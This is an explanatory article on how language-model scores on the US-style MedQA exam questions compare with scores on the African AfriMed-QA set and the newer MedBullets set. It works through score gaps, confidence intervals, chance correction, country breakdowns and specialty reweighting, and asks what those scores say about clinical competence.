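# From US licensing exams to regional medical questions: what AI test scores say about clinical competence

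## What the licensing-exam score and the regional score each measure

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write replies to prompts. Researchers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. A common set is MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and the best models now answer more than 96% of them correctly. Clinicians outside the US have written question sets for their own students and exams, and many models score lower on those. AfriMed-QA is the first large set from across Africa.

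The gap is a model's accuracy on MedQA minus its accuracy on the regional set, in percentage points. A model that gets 90% on MedQA and 82% on a regional set has a gap of 8 points. How to interpret those 8 points depends on what each set contains, which is hard to tell from the sets' names.

### What a pass shows about a human candidate

A doctor in the United States needs a licence from a state medical board, and every board accepts the USMLE as part of the evidence for granting one. The exam dates from 1992 and has three parts. According to USMLE (2026), Step 1 covers the sciences basic to medicine, and Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge needed to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice, and most doctors take it during residency, the years of supervised work after medical school. Several hundred volunteer educators and clinicians write and update the material.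 The USMLE program says at least two committees examine each question and remove whatever no longer fits current practice.

According to the USMLE program, a candidate who passes understands and can apply medical knowledge, clinical concepts and "fundamental patient-centered skills". A pass is weaker evidence of those skills than it once was, because Step 2 now tests only knowledge. It used to include a separate Clinical Skills exam, in which candidates examined actors playing patients. The American University of the Caribbean's *How Many USMLE Exams Are There?* (2015, since updated) explains that the examiners suspended this exam in 2020 and dropped it permanently in 2021.

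The program also cites research by the National Board of Medical Examiners, one of its two owners, in which higher USMLE scores are associated with better patient outcomes. The people in that research had been through medical school, where teachers watched them take histories and examine patients. Graduates then train under supervision for more years before they work alone. A state board considers the exam score together with all of this training. A language model has had none of it, so the research on human scores does not automatically apply to a model.

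### Where MedQA's questions come from

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA as a hard test for question-answering software. The test has parts from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, but "MedQA" here means only the US part, which has 12,723 questions in English.

The MedQA paper describes its material as a mix of real exams and mock tests, all free to read online. But the websites it lists for the US part are Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, which are study sites for students preparing for the exam. Official USMLE questions are confidential, and the program threatens legal action against anyone who reproduces them, even from memory. MedQA is therefore probably best treated as a collection of practice questions that imitate the licensing exam, and the official two-committee review does not guarantee their quality.

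Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, shuffled the answers and deleted one wrong answer at random from each question, leaving four options. They then randomly split the questions into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. A MedQA score is normally the percentage of those 1,273 questions that a model answers correctly. The deletion made the test a little easier than its source material, because random guessing scores 25% instead of 20%, and a candidate undecided between the right answer and one wrong answer has a one-in-four chance that the wrong one was deleted.

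An invented item shows the usual shape:

> A 34-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of three months of palpitations and trouble tolerating heat. She has lost 5 kg although she eats well. Her pulse is 108/min. Her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged and not tender, and her eyes protrude slightly. Blood tests show an undetectable level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a high level of free thyroxine. Which of the following is the most likely cause of her condition?
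>
> A. Antibodies that stimulate the thyroid's hormone receptor
> B. A single overactive thyroid nodule
> C. Viral inflammation of the thyroid
> D. Too much thyroid medication
>
> Key: A

The stem is the patient's story and the question at the end. The options are the four possible answers. The answer key lists the options that the test writers count as correct, one per item in MedQA. To score a model, a program compares the letter the model picks with the letter in the key.

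To answer this question, the reader has to recognise Graves' disease from the findings and then recall what causes it. Most MedQA questions work this way. Of 100 that Jin and colleagues sampled, 98 described a patient and 2 asked only for a fact. They also had two doctors check another sample against 18 standard English-language textbooks, and the doctors found enough information in them to answer 88% of the questions. A high MedQA score therefore means that a model can apply textbook medicine to a tidy written case. The question writer has already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and has listed the right answer among the options.

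### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The first results were poor. The best system that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. It combined a textbook search tool, which scored 36.1% on its own, with a small language model trained on biomedical papers.

Two years later, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) at Google reported in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* that a general model, Flan-PaLM, scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. They also had people judge its longer written answers and found serious shortcomings. Med-PaLM, the medical version they then built, remained "inferior to clinicians". In the follow-up, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) gave Med-PaLM's score as 67.2% and called it the first model to exceed a "passing" score. People usually quote a pass mark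 of 60%, but it did not come with the questions. Jin and colleagues published no human score for MedQA because, they said, human results vary too much. The 2023 paper also reported 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 and 86.1% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

By 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, had stopped running MedQA on new releases because the benchmark had saturated, meaning that top scores were too close to the ceiling to distinguish the best models. In the final ranking in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), OpenAI's o1 is first at 96.52%, with GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview less than 0.2 points behind. The order at the top is mostly noise, since o1 came out in 2024 and still ranks above its own successors.

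For its figure, Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA. The test split has only 1,273, so at least 727 must have come from the portions that developers are free to use in building their models. Scores on the full test split are the cleaner comparison. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) ran all the test questions in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, got 40 wrong and scored 96.86%. The statistical uncertainty is about one point either way, so the result is effectively a tie with o1. Freyer and colleagues also flagged 108 questions that may depend on a picture the text-only set lacks, but excluding them raised the score only to 96.91%.

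Only the largest models have saturated MedQA, however. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen current models and found MedQA scores from 67.5% to 94.7%. The small models, which a hospital can run on its own machines without sending patient data outside, scored well below the larger ones, so the MedQA score still helps a hospital choose among them.

### What went into AfriMed-QA

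In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) set out to build a large English-language question set that drew on African medicine. They collected 15,275 questions from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries, using a web platform that the company Intron Health had built to record clinical speech. The project's partners included the University of Cape Coast and the Federation of African Medical Students Association, according to Asiedu's Google Research post about the work, *AfriMed-QA* (2025).

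Thirteen of the 16 countries are in Africa, and Nigeria alone supplied about half of all the questions. The paper also counts 320 questions from the Philippines, 30 from the United States and 19 from Australia, although Asiedu's post places all 16 countries in Africa and elsewhere gives the number as 12.

The project recruited medical trainees and clinicians through professional associations, social media and the existing platform, and paid them by the hour. It separately recruited professors from medical schools in five countries as experts. It told clinicians to favour questions relevant to African health care, use only African sources, and leave out material such as USMLE preparation questions. No one could submit more than 300 questions. A team of clinicians checked submissions against reference works, and only contributors with at least 80% positive reviews could add to the set. The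 professors gave the correct answers to their multiple-choice questions without explanations, which makes doubtful answers harder for outsiders to check.

The result is really several datasets under one name:

| Source | Multiple choice | Short written answer | Consumer queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,910 | 359 | none | 4,269 |
| Crowdsourced | 129 | 877 | 10,000 | 11,006 |

Consumer queries are questions a patient might ask a local doctor, which contributors wrote in response to a short scenario. They have no answer options and no single right answer. Only the 3,910 expert multiple-choice questions can sensibly be compared with MedQA, and they are less geographically diverse than the headline implies. Ghana supplied 1,495 and Nigeria 1,452, together three quarters of the set. Kenya supplied 562 and Malawi 347. South Africa supplied 54, all in paediatrics.

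Some questions from African professors surely test something particular to Africa, but not all do. Asiedu lists what can differ between regions, including how common a disease is, what drugs are called, which screening the authorities recommend and what patients can afford. A question about the next step for a child with fever may have one answer where malaria is common and another in Boston. But a sample item printed by Olatunji and colleagues describes a 29-year-old woman with muscle weakness, raised muscle enzymes and a positive HIV test, and the correct answer is polymyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. That item could appear in an American study guide. The dataset's builders selected questions mainly by where they came from, and the published instructions do not require that the right answer differ from the American one. The AfriMed-QA score therefore measures accuracy on what medical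 teachers in a few African countries think is worth asking, and a good part of that is the same medicine that students learn everywhere.

### From a high score to a competent model

When a model scores 96% on US licensing questions, people are tempted to conclude that it is clinically competent, and then that it is competent anywhere because the body works the same way everywhere.

The first step uses written exams as a stand-in for clinical work. Whether they can serve as one is a question of construct validity (whether a test measures the ability its users say it measures). Researchers have done little to check this. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 44.5% tested the kind of knowledge covered by licensing exams and 5% used data from real patient care.

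Even for a human doctor, passing the USMLE is weak evidence of competence to practise in another country. It does not entitle a doctor to practise in Accra, for example. Olatunji and colleagues point out that doctors need certification country by country because practice varies.

A regional question set partly tests the second step, because it changes the place but keeps the general form of the test. GPT-4o, for instance, scored about nine points lower on AfriMed-QA's expert questions than on MedQA. Olatunji and colleagues tend to attribute the difference to a lack of African medical knowledge in models trained mostly on Western material. They may be right, but the two question sets also differ in many ways besides geography.

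One of those differences is whether a model has already seen the test. MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions or answers may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Training on MedQA's 10,178 training questions, as Google did with Med-PaLM 2, is a separate matter because those questions are meant for that purpose, though it does give a model practice with the exam's style. Contamination need not widen the gap between the two scores. Google has since used AfriMed-QA to help train its medical model MedGemma, so for that model the regional score may be the inflated one.

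The explanations worth testing are these, and several could be true of the same gap:

- Scoring faults: the scoring program misreads a model's answer, or the answer key is wrong.
- Contamination: the model has already seen MedQA's questions, which inflates the higher of the two scores.
- Question format: the sets differ in the number of options or in how their authors phrase things.
- Reasoning depth: one set asks for more steps between the stem and the answer.
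- Difficulty and subject mix: the regional questions are harder for everyone, or fall more often in specialties where models are weak.
- Local knowledge: the right answer depends on diseases, drugs or guidelines of the region, and the model does not know them.
- Language: the model stumbles over regional wording, even when the medicine is familiar.

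## Computing the gap: AfriMed-QA against MedQA

How much there is to explain depends on the model. Olatunji and colleagues ran 29 models on both MedQA and AfriMed-QA's expert multiple-choice questions. Those models date from 2023 and 2024 and are history now, but the calculation is the same for any model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of them on the African questions, scored 88.14% on MedQA and 79.28% on AfriMed-QA:

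> 88.14 − 79.28 = 8.86 points

GPT-4o got 11.9% of the MedQA questions and 20.7% of the AfriMed-QA questions wrong, which is about 75% more errors per question on AfriMed-QA. The gap looks smaller in terms of accuracy because the model still answered almost four in five AfriMed-QA questions correctly.

Here are nine of the 29 models, in order of MedQA score. A negative gap means the model did better on the African questions.

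| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA (expert) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.1% | 73.8% | 4.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 68.4% | 67.1% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1% | 64.5% | −2.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | −0.3 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% | −8.0 |
| Meditron 7B | 53.3% | 51.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.8% | 17.3% | 15.5 |

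Across all 29 models, the mean drop from MedQA to AfriMed-QA is about 2.1 points and the median is 1.6. Eight models scored higher on AfriMed-QA. GPT-4o's nine-point drop, the figure people are most likely to quote, is far from typical. The average drop is 5.1 points for the seven models that scored above 75% on MedQA and little more than 1 point for the other 22.

The two oddest rows probably have little to do with medicine. Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, scored 17.3% on questions where random guessing would score about 20%. A model that does worse than guessing has usually failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program can read. Without it, the mean drop across the remaining 28 models falls to about 1.6 points. OpenBioLLM 70B is a medical version of Llama 3 70B, but it scored almost 20 points below Llama 3 70B on MedQA. Its negative gap may therefore reflect a MedQA score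 that is too low more than strength in African medicine.

A follow-up from October 2025, *Probing the Surgical Competence of LLMs*, tested more than 40 models on 3,900 of the expert questions. Its top models were OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with mean accuracies above 82%. On MedQA, Vals AI measured o1 at 96.5%. If o1's AfriMed-QA score is close to 82%, its gap is about 14 points, wider than GPT-4o's. But the two scores come from different teams, and GPT-4o scored about three points higher in the follow-up than in the original paper. A difference of that size can come from the prompt, the scoring program or the averaging method, so it is safer to calculate a gap from two scores measured by the same team.

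### Which questions the percentages cover

Several versions of MedQA are in use, so the scores used to compute a gap should be comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* has 1,000 questions, and Vals AI drew 2,000. Olatunji and colleagues describe MedQA by its full size of 12,723 questions, so it is unclear whether they used all of it or only the test split.

The published percentages show that the comparison is between MedQA's standard test split, which has 1,273 questions, and the full set of 3,910 AfriMed-QA expert questions. This is the right comparison to make. Because the number of right answers has to be whole, only certain scores are possible on a test of a given length. With very few exceptions, the published MedQA scores are possible on 1,273 questions. GPT-4o's 88.14%, for example, is 1,122 right answers. The AfriMed-QA scores fit a total of 3,910 in the same way, and GPT-4o's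 79.28% is 3,100 right answers.

AfriMed-QA also exists in more than one version, and here the choice matters a lot. The same paper gives GPT-4o another score, 85.0%, in an experiment on whether asking for an explanation changes a model's accuracy. The percentages in that experiment fit a total of 3,000 questions. In a separate abstract, Olatunji and colleagues describe 3,000 multiple-choice questions with written rationales, which the professors who wrote the expert questions did not provide. A public catalogue lists 6,910 items for the dataset, exactly 3,000 plus 3,910. The 3,000 questions are therefore probably a separate set.

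On those 3,000 questions, GPT-4o's gap is only 3.1 points. Both figures come from the model's actual scores, so someone could quote either as "the AfriMed-QA gap". They probably differ because of who wrote the questions, since the paper's charts suggest that models scored higher on questions from trainees than on questions from professors. The expert set remains the better comparison, but anyone who reports a gap should say which set it came from.

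### The margin of error

If the same professors had written another 3,910 questions of the same kind, GPT-4o would not have scored exactly 79.28% on them. Part of any gap between the two tests is due to chance in which questions each one included, and a 95% interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. If someone repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap.

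The calculation needs the two scores, written as fractions p₁ and p₂, and the numbers of questions, n₁ and n₂. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical size of random error, is

> √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For GPT-4o:

> MedQA: 0.8814 × 0.1186 / 1,273 = 0.0000821
>
> AfriMed-QA: 0.7928 × 0.2072 / 3,910 = 0.0000420
>
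> Standard error: √0.0001241 = 0.0111, or 1.11 points
>
> Interval: 8.9 ± 2.2 points, from about 6.7 to 11.0

Chance alone is a very poor explanation for GPT-4o's gap. MedQA contributes about two thirds of the variance (the quantity under the square root) because it has fewer questions, so adding questions to AfriMed-QA would do little to narrow the interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap is 5.6 ± 2.4 points, which is also clearly above zero.

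A smaller model that scores around 60% on both tests has a wider margin of error, about 3.1 points, because scores near the middle of the scale vary more by chance. The median drop of 1.6 points is well within that margin. For Phi-3 Medium, Mixtral and Meditron, the data are consistent with a small gap in either direction or no gap.

GPT-4o's gap is 3.3 points wider than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. That difference is borderline, because its margin of error is also about 3.3 points if all four scores are treated as independent. The scores aren't really independent, since both models answered the same questions and will tend to fail on the same hard ones. Comparing the models question by question would probably reduce the margin enough to show whether their gaps differ.

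The formula assumes that the 3,910 AfriMed-QA questions are independent draws from a large pool, which is doubtful. According to *Probing the Surgical Competence of LLMs*, 20 professors developed the set, an average of almost 200 questions each. Each professor has favourite topics, a style of wording and a level of difficulty, so two questions from the same professor tend to be more alike than two from different professors. Another 200 questions from the same professor would therefore add less information than 200 from ten new professors.

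Survey statisticians handle this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per writer and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on two questions from the same writer. Nobody has published ρ for AfriMed-QA, but even a small value matters when m is large. If ρ were 0.02, the variance on the AfriMed-QA side would be almost five times as large, and the interval around GPT-4o's gap would widen from ±2.2 to about ±3.3. It would then run from 5.5 to 12.2, which is still clearly above zero and would probably reflect the uncertainty better.

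Intervals of this kind don't account for mistakes in the answer key or the scoring program. These mistakes shift the score in the same direction each time, so a larger sample doesn't remove them.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Random guessing scores 25% on MedQA but only 20% on a test with five options. To put tests with different numbers of options on one scale, testers often use chance-corrected accuracy:

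> (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of random guessing. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

To find c for AfriMed-QA, one needs to know how many options its questions have. Olatunji and colleagues give these counts:

| Options | Questions | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,718 | 20% |
| 4 | 196 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 85 | 50% |

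The average chance of a lucky guess is 21.2%. But the counts add up to 3,000, so they almost certainly describe the other set and not the expert questions. Using them for the expert set is an assumption, although most of those questions seem to have five options too. With that caveat, GPT-4o's corrected scores are:

> MedQA: (0.881 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.842
>
> AfriMed-QA: (0.793 − 0.212) / 0.788 = 0.737

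The corrected gap is about 10.5 points, up from 8.9. It would be 10.1 if every expert question had five options and 11.8 if every one had four, so uncertainty about option counts doesn't change it much.

The gap grows mostly because the correction rescales the scores, not because the fifth option was hiding part of the problem. The range from guessing to perfect was 75 points on MedQA and about 79 on AfriMed-QA before the correction, and is 100 on each after it, so most differences between scores grow. If GPT-4o knew the answers to the same share of questions on AfriMed-QA as on MedQA (84.2%) and guessed at the rest, it would score 87.5% on AfriMed-QA, only 0.6 points below its MedQA score. The number of options therefore accounts for less than one point of the original 8.9-point gap.

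For weaker models, correcting for guessing often moves the gap in the opposite direction. Meditron's 2.3-point gap disappears, and Mixtral, which had tied, scores 3.0 points higher on the African questions. These models guess more often, so they benefited more from MedQA's shorter list of options.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. But models can often rule out two options and guess between the rest, in which case the corrected score overstates what they know. It's best to report the raw gap first and the corrected gap next to it.

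### Why stronger models lose more

The gap grows with the MedQA score, from just over 1 point for the weaker models to 5.1 points for the strongest seven. Guessing can't explain this, because the extra answer option should lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's, by about 2 points for a model that scores 60% on MedQA and 0.6 for GPT-4o. Correcting for chance makes the trend steeper.

Part of the trend could come from how the models were sorted. Choosing the models with the highest MedQA scores tends to select those whose scores overstate their ability, either through luck or because they trained on MedQA questions or similar study material. Those advantages don't carry over to a new test. Luck is the smaller part, since the margin of error on a single MedQA score is only about 2 points, but familiarity with the material could matter much more. Sorting the models by their average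 score on the two tests would show the trend more fairly.

Mistakes in the regional answer key would also produce a gap. Suppose 8% of the keys on a five-option test are wrong. A model whose true accuracy is 90% loses about 7 points, because it gets no credit for correct answers to those questions. A model at 50% loses about 3, because it would have missed many of those questions anyway and sometimes matches a wrong key by chance. A model that guesses at random loses nothing. MedQA has faulty questions too, so the effect on the gap depends on how many more the regional set has.

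A lack of local knowledge would produce much the same pattern, with strong models losing more points than weak ones. If one question in ten depends on a national guideline that neither model was trained on, a strong model loses points on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, while a weak model would have missed half of them anyway.

The two tests may also measure different skills. MedQA mostly presents long patient cases. If AfriMed-QA has more direct factual questions, small models that struggle with long cases would do relatively well on it, which would hide any other weakness. Larger models can follow long cases, so they would not get this relative advantage. This would help explain why several small models did better on the African questions.

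A flaw in MedQA, a flaw in AfriMed-QA or a real weakness in the models would therefore explain the trend about equally well. The 29 models also provide less evidence than 29 independent results would, because they all answered the same questions and many come from the same few families.

### The gap by country

The overall AfriMed-QA score is an average over five countries, and GPT-4o's results differ greatly among them. In this table, each country's gap is GPT-4o's MedQA score minus its score on that country's questions. The last column multiplies the gap by the country's share of the questions.

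| Country | Questions | GPT-4o | Gap, with 95% margin | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 562 | 87% | 1 ± 3 | 0.2 |
| Malawi | 347 | 85% | 3 ± 4 | 0.3 |
| Ghana | 1,495 | 82% | 6 ± 3 | 2.3 |
| Nigeria | 1,452 | 73% | 15 ± 3 | 5.6 |
| South Africa | 54 | 70% | 18 ± 12 | 0.3 |

(The contributions add up to 8.7 and not 8.9 because the paper rounds the country scores.)

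Almost two thirds of the gap comes from the Nigerian questions. Without them, GPT-4o would score about 83% and the gap would be about 5 points. There is no detectable gap on the Kenyan questions.

GPT-4o scored lowest on the South African questions, at 70%, and this score has the least evidence behind it. It is based on 54 paediatrics questions, and its margin of error runs from about 58% to 82%. We can infer almost nothing from it about how the model would do on South African medicine in general. It would be fairer to compare it with scores on paediatrics questions from the other countries.

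The Nigerian result is much better supported. Of the twelve models in the paper's country table, eleven score between 7 and 14 points lower on Nigerian questions than on Kenyan ones. The twelfth, Meta's Llama 3 405B, has 81% for Kenya and 26% for Nigeria, which can't be right. Olatunji and colleagues rank this model among their top three overall, ahead of GPT-4 at 75.7%. Given its scores in the other four countries, it would need at least 68% on the Nigerian questions to rank that high. The paper's 48% average for Nigeria is also wrong, because the twelve listed scores average 56% even with the faulty one included. The scores of individual models are therefore better figures to quote for how badly models do on Nigerian questions.

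Sources also disagree about how much of the set is Nigerian. Asiedu's post about the work of Olatunji and colleagues says more than half of the expert questions came from Nigeria, while the paper's counts give 37%. GPT-4o's scores fit the paper's counts better. Weighting its country scores by those counts gives an overall score of 79.5%, close to the published 79.3%. If half of the questions were Nigerian, the overall score would be about 78%.

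A gap of 15 points in one country and about zero in another suggests that something about the particular questions matters, such as their subject, their difficulty or who wrote them. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) gives the most popular explanation, which is that differences in disease burden, clinical presentation and health care infrastructure probably account for part of the gap. That may be true, but a model that lacked knowledge of African medicine in general should also struggle with Kenyan questions, unless those questions happen to contain little that is local.

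The countries supplied very different mixes of subjects, but this can explain only part of why GPT-4o scores 14 points lower on the Nigerian questions than on the Kenyan ones. Nigeria supplied 243 of the 293 pathology questions and Kenya supplied none, but pathology makes up only about 17% of the Nigerian questions. If GPT-4o had answered the other Nigerian questions as well as the Kenyan ones, it would have had to get about 3% of the pathology questions right, far below guessing, to bring its Nigerian total down to 73%. Nigeria also supplied 312 of the 660 questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, but these make up only 21% of its questions, compared with 36% of Kenya's, so they don't explain the gap either. Either the Nigerian questions are harder within the same specialty, or their answer keys have more problems.

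### How specialty mix can create a gap

Models do better in some branches of medicine than in others. *Probing the Surgical Competence of LLMs* found that even the top models consistently underperformed in surgery, pathology and obstetrics. The pattern also appears outside Africa. On the French exam questions of *MediQAl*, GPT-4o scored 70% in dermatology and 52% in gynaecology and obstetrics. OpenAI's newer o3 scored higher in both, at 83% and 69%, but the gap was still 14 points.

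Such differences can create a gap between two tests even when the model is equally good at both. In this invented example, a model has exactly the same accuracy in each specialty whether the question is American or regional:

| Specialty | Accuracy on both tests | Share of US test | Share of regional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 92% | 70% | 30% |
| Obstetrics | 80% | 20% | 40% |
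| Pathology | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Total score | | 87.4% | 80.6% |

The US total is 0.70 × 92 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.10 × 70 = 87.4. The regional total uses the same accuracies with the regional shares and comes to 80.6. The 6.8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in shares, not from where the questions were written.

Reweighting the regional test to match the US test's mix of specialties eliminates the gap. The calculation multiplies the model's accuracy in each specialty on the regional test by that specialty's share of the US test, then adds up the results. The reweighted regional score is 87.4%.

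If the model really is worse at regional obstetrics, scoring 75% instead of 80%, the regional total falls to 78.6% and the raw gap is 8.8 points. Reweighting to the US shares leaves a gap of 1.0 points, because obstetrics is a small part of the US test. Applying the regional shares to both tests leaves 2.0 points. Both results are correct. The first measures how much worse the model would do on a regional test with the American mix of subjects, and the second measures how much worse it does on the mix that the regional examiners chose, which is usually more relevant to a hospital in the region.

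Doing this for AfriMed-QA takes some work because MedQA's questions come without specialty labels. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* describes one way to add them, in which the language model Llama 3 70B sorted medical exam questions into 17 categories and people checked random samples of the result. Both tests would need the same sorting, so that a question about a heart attack in pregnancy doesn't count as cardiology in one and obstetrics in the other.

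Some specialties in AfriMed-QA also have too few questions to give precise scores. The expert set has only 71 questions labelled internal medicine and 29 labelled dermatology. If a model gets 80% on the 71 internal medicine questions, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. MedQA may well have a much larger share of internal medicine, in which case much of the reweighted score would depend on those 71 questions. Merging related specialties before reweighting would reduce the problem but make the correction cruder.

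Even without the labels, we can roughly estimate how much of the gap specialty mix could explain. General surgery, pathology, and obstetrics and gynaecology make up 1,441 of the 3,910 expert questions, or 37%. In the most extreme case, MedQA would have no questions from these fields, and GPT-4o would do as well on all other African questions as it does on MedQA. Specialty mix would then explain the whole gap only if GPT-4o scored 64% in the three weak fields, 24 points below the rest. MedQA does cover these fields, so the real difference would have to be even larger. On the French exams, the same model's scores in dermatology and obstetrics differed by 18 points. Specialty mix probably explains some of GPT-4o's 8.9-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

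## Comparing the gap with other exams and with newer models

GPT-4o's 8.9-point gap comes from comparing one American test with one African test, AfriMed-QA. Besides covering a different region, AfriMed-QA is also newer, and different people chose its topics, wrote its answer options and set its difficulty. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and comparing only two tests can't show which one did.

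A control set that differs from MedQA in only one respect, such as being newer, can help narrow down the cause of the gap, because any drop in score should come from that difference. If models also lose eight points on new American questions, the eight-point loss on African questions is not in itself evidence that they are weak in African medicine. If they lose nothing on new American questions, region becomes a better explanation. No real question set differs from MedQA in exactly one respect, but a few come close enough to be useful.

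### A similar drop on new American questions

The closest control is MedBullets, a set of patient cases written for students preparing for the USMLE. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on MedBullets, MedQA and two other benchmarks in September 2026. They chose one smaller and one larger model from each of six providers (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta, Mistral and Google), then added two open-weight models, which anyone can download, because OpenAI and Qwen don't disclose the size of their larger models. The models date from July 2024 to July 2026 and don't include any from Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

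Each model answered 3,076 questions:

- 1,273 from MedQA, which is the full test split
- 1,000 from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams
- 500 from PubMedQA, which gives the abstract of a published study and asks whether it supports the answer yes, no or maybe to a research question
- 303 from MedBullets

All the models got the same prompt and ran at the setting that makes their answers most repeatable. The gaps below therefore all come from one team using one method. Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran the questions with the options withheld and tested whether models could reconstruct hidden questions, but these are the ordinary multiple-choice results:

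| Model | Group | MedQA | MedBullets | Gap | MedMCQA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | larger | 94.7% | 89.1% | 5.5 | 83.8% | 10.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | larger | 94.7% | 87.8% | 6.9 | 83.8% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | larger | 94.4% | 87.5% | 7.0 | 82.4% | 12.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | larger | 92.0% | 82.5% | 9.5 | 79.7% | 12.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | larger | 89.9% | 79.2% | 10.7 | 79.4% | 10.5 |
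| Mistral Large 3 | larger | 88.8% | 82.2% | 6.6 | 80.8% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | smaller | 94.0% | 88.4% | 5.5 | 81.8% | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | smaller | 91.9% | 77.2% | 14.7 | 74.1% | 17.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | smaller | 85.5% | 69.3% | 16.2 | 73.0% | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | smaller | 85.3% | 72.3% | 13.0 | 68.8% | 16.5 |
| Ministral 8B | smaller | 77.4% | 63.0% | 14.3 | 69.3% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | smaller | 67.5% | 57.4% | 10.1 | 58.4% | 9.1 |
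| Qwen 3.5 35B | added | 91.9% | 81.2% | 10.7 | 77.3% | 14.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | added | 90.6% | 84.2% | 6.4 | 75.5% | 15.1 |

Every model scored lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. The average drop was 7.7 points for the six larger models and 12.3 for the six smaller ones. On AfriMed-QA, GPT-4o scored 8.9 points lower than on MedQA, and the seven strongest models of 2023 and 2024 scored 5.1 points lower on average. The MedBullets results show that scores can fall as much as they did on AfriMed-QA even when the region, language and target exam stay the same.

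MedBullets has only 303 questions, so each model's gap is imprecise. GPT-5.6 Luna's is 5.5 ± 3.7 points, which is clearly above zero but could be anywhere from about 2 to 9. All fourteen models' gaps are in the same direction, but if these questions happen to be unusually hard, every gap in the column is too large.

The smaller models lose more points mostly because they already make more mistakes on MedQA. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate rose from 5.3% on MedQA to 10.9% on MedBullets, and MedGemma 4B's rose from 14.5% to 30.7%. Both rates roughly doubled, but MedGemma 4B lost about three times as many points as GPT-5.6 Luna. Twelve of the fourteen models made between 1.6 and 2.3 times as many errors per question on MedBullets as on MedQA, as we would expect if MedBullets were simply a harder test. GPT-4o made 1.75 times as many errors on AfriMed-QA as on MedQA, which is within that range.

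Most of the drop in scores from MedQA to MedBullets comes from questions that at least one current model can answer, not from broken or impossible ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the share of questions that all twelve paired models got right was 52% on MedQA but only 33% on MedBullets. The share that all twelve got wrong was 0.9% on MedQA and 1.7% on MedBullets.

### How good a control is MedBullets?

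The set comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024). The study site Medbullets had been posting links on X to practice questions, and the researchers collected 308 that were publicly available between April 2022 and December 2023. MedQA also contains questions from Medbullets, obtained in March 2021. The two sets therefore partly share a source and a house style, but none of the newer questions appear in MedQA, which makes the newer set a more closely matched control than most.

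One difference besides age is that MedBullets covers only Steps 2 and 3 of the USMLE, while more than half of the MedQA test questions are for Step 1. Chen and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap in scores. GPT-4, the best of the seven models they tested, scored 78.6% on MedQA and 66.2% on the four-option version of MedBullets, a gap of 12.4 points. Within MedQA, it scored 77.8% on the Step 1 questions and 79.6% on the Step 2 and 3 questions, so the Step 1 questions did not make MedQA easier. Five of the other models scored 5 to 9 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, and MedAlpaca, a small medical model, scored 3 points higher.

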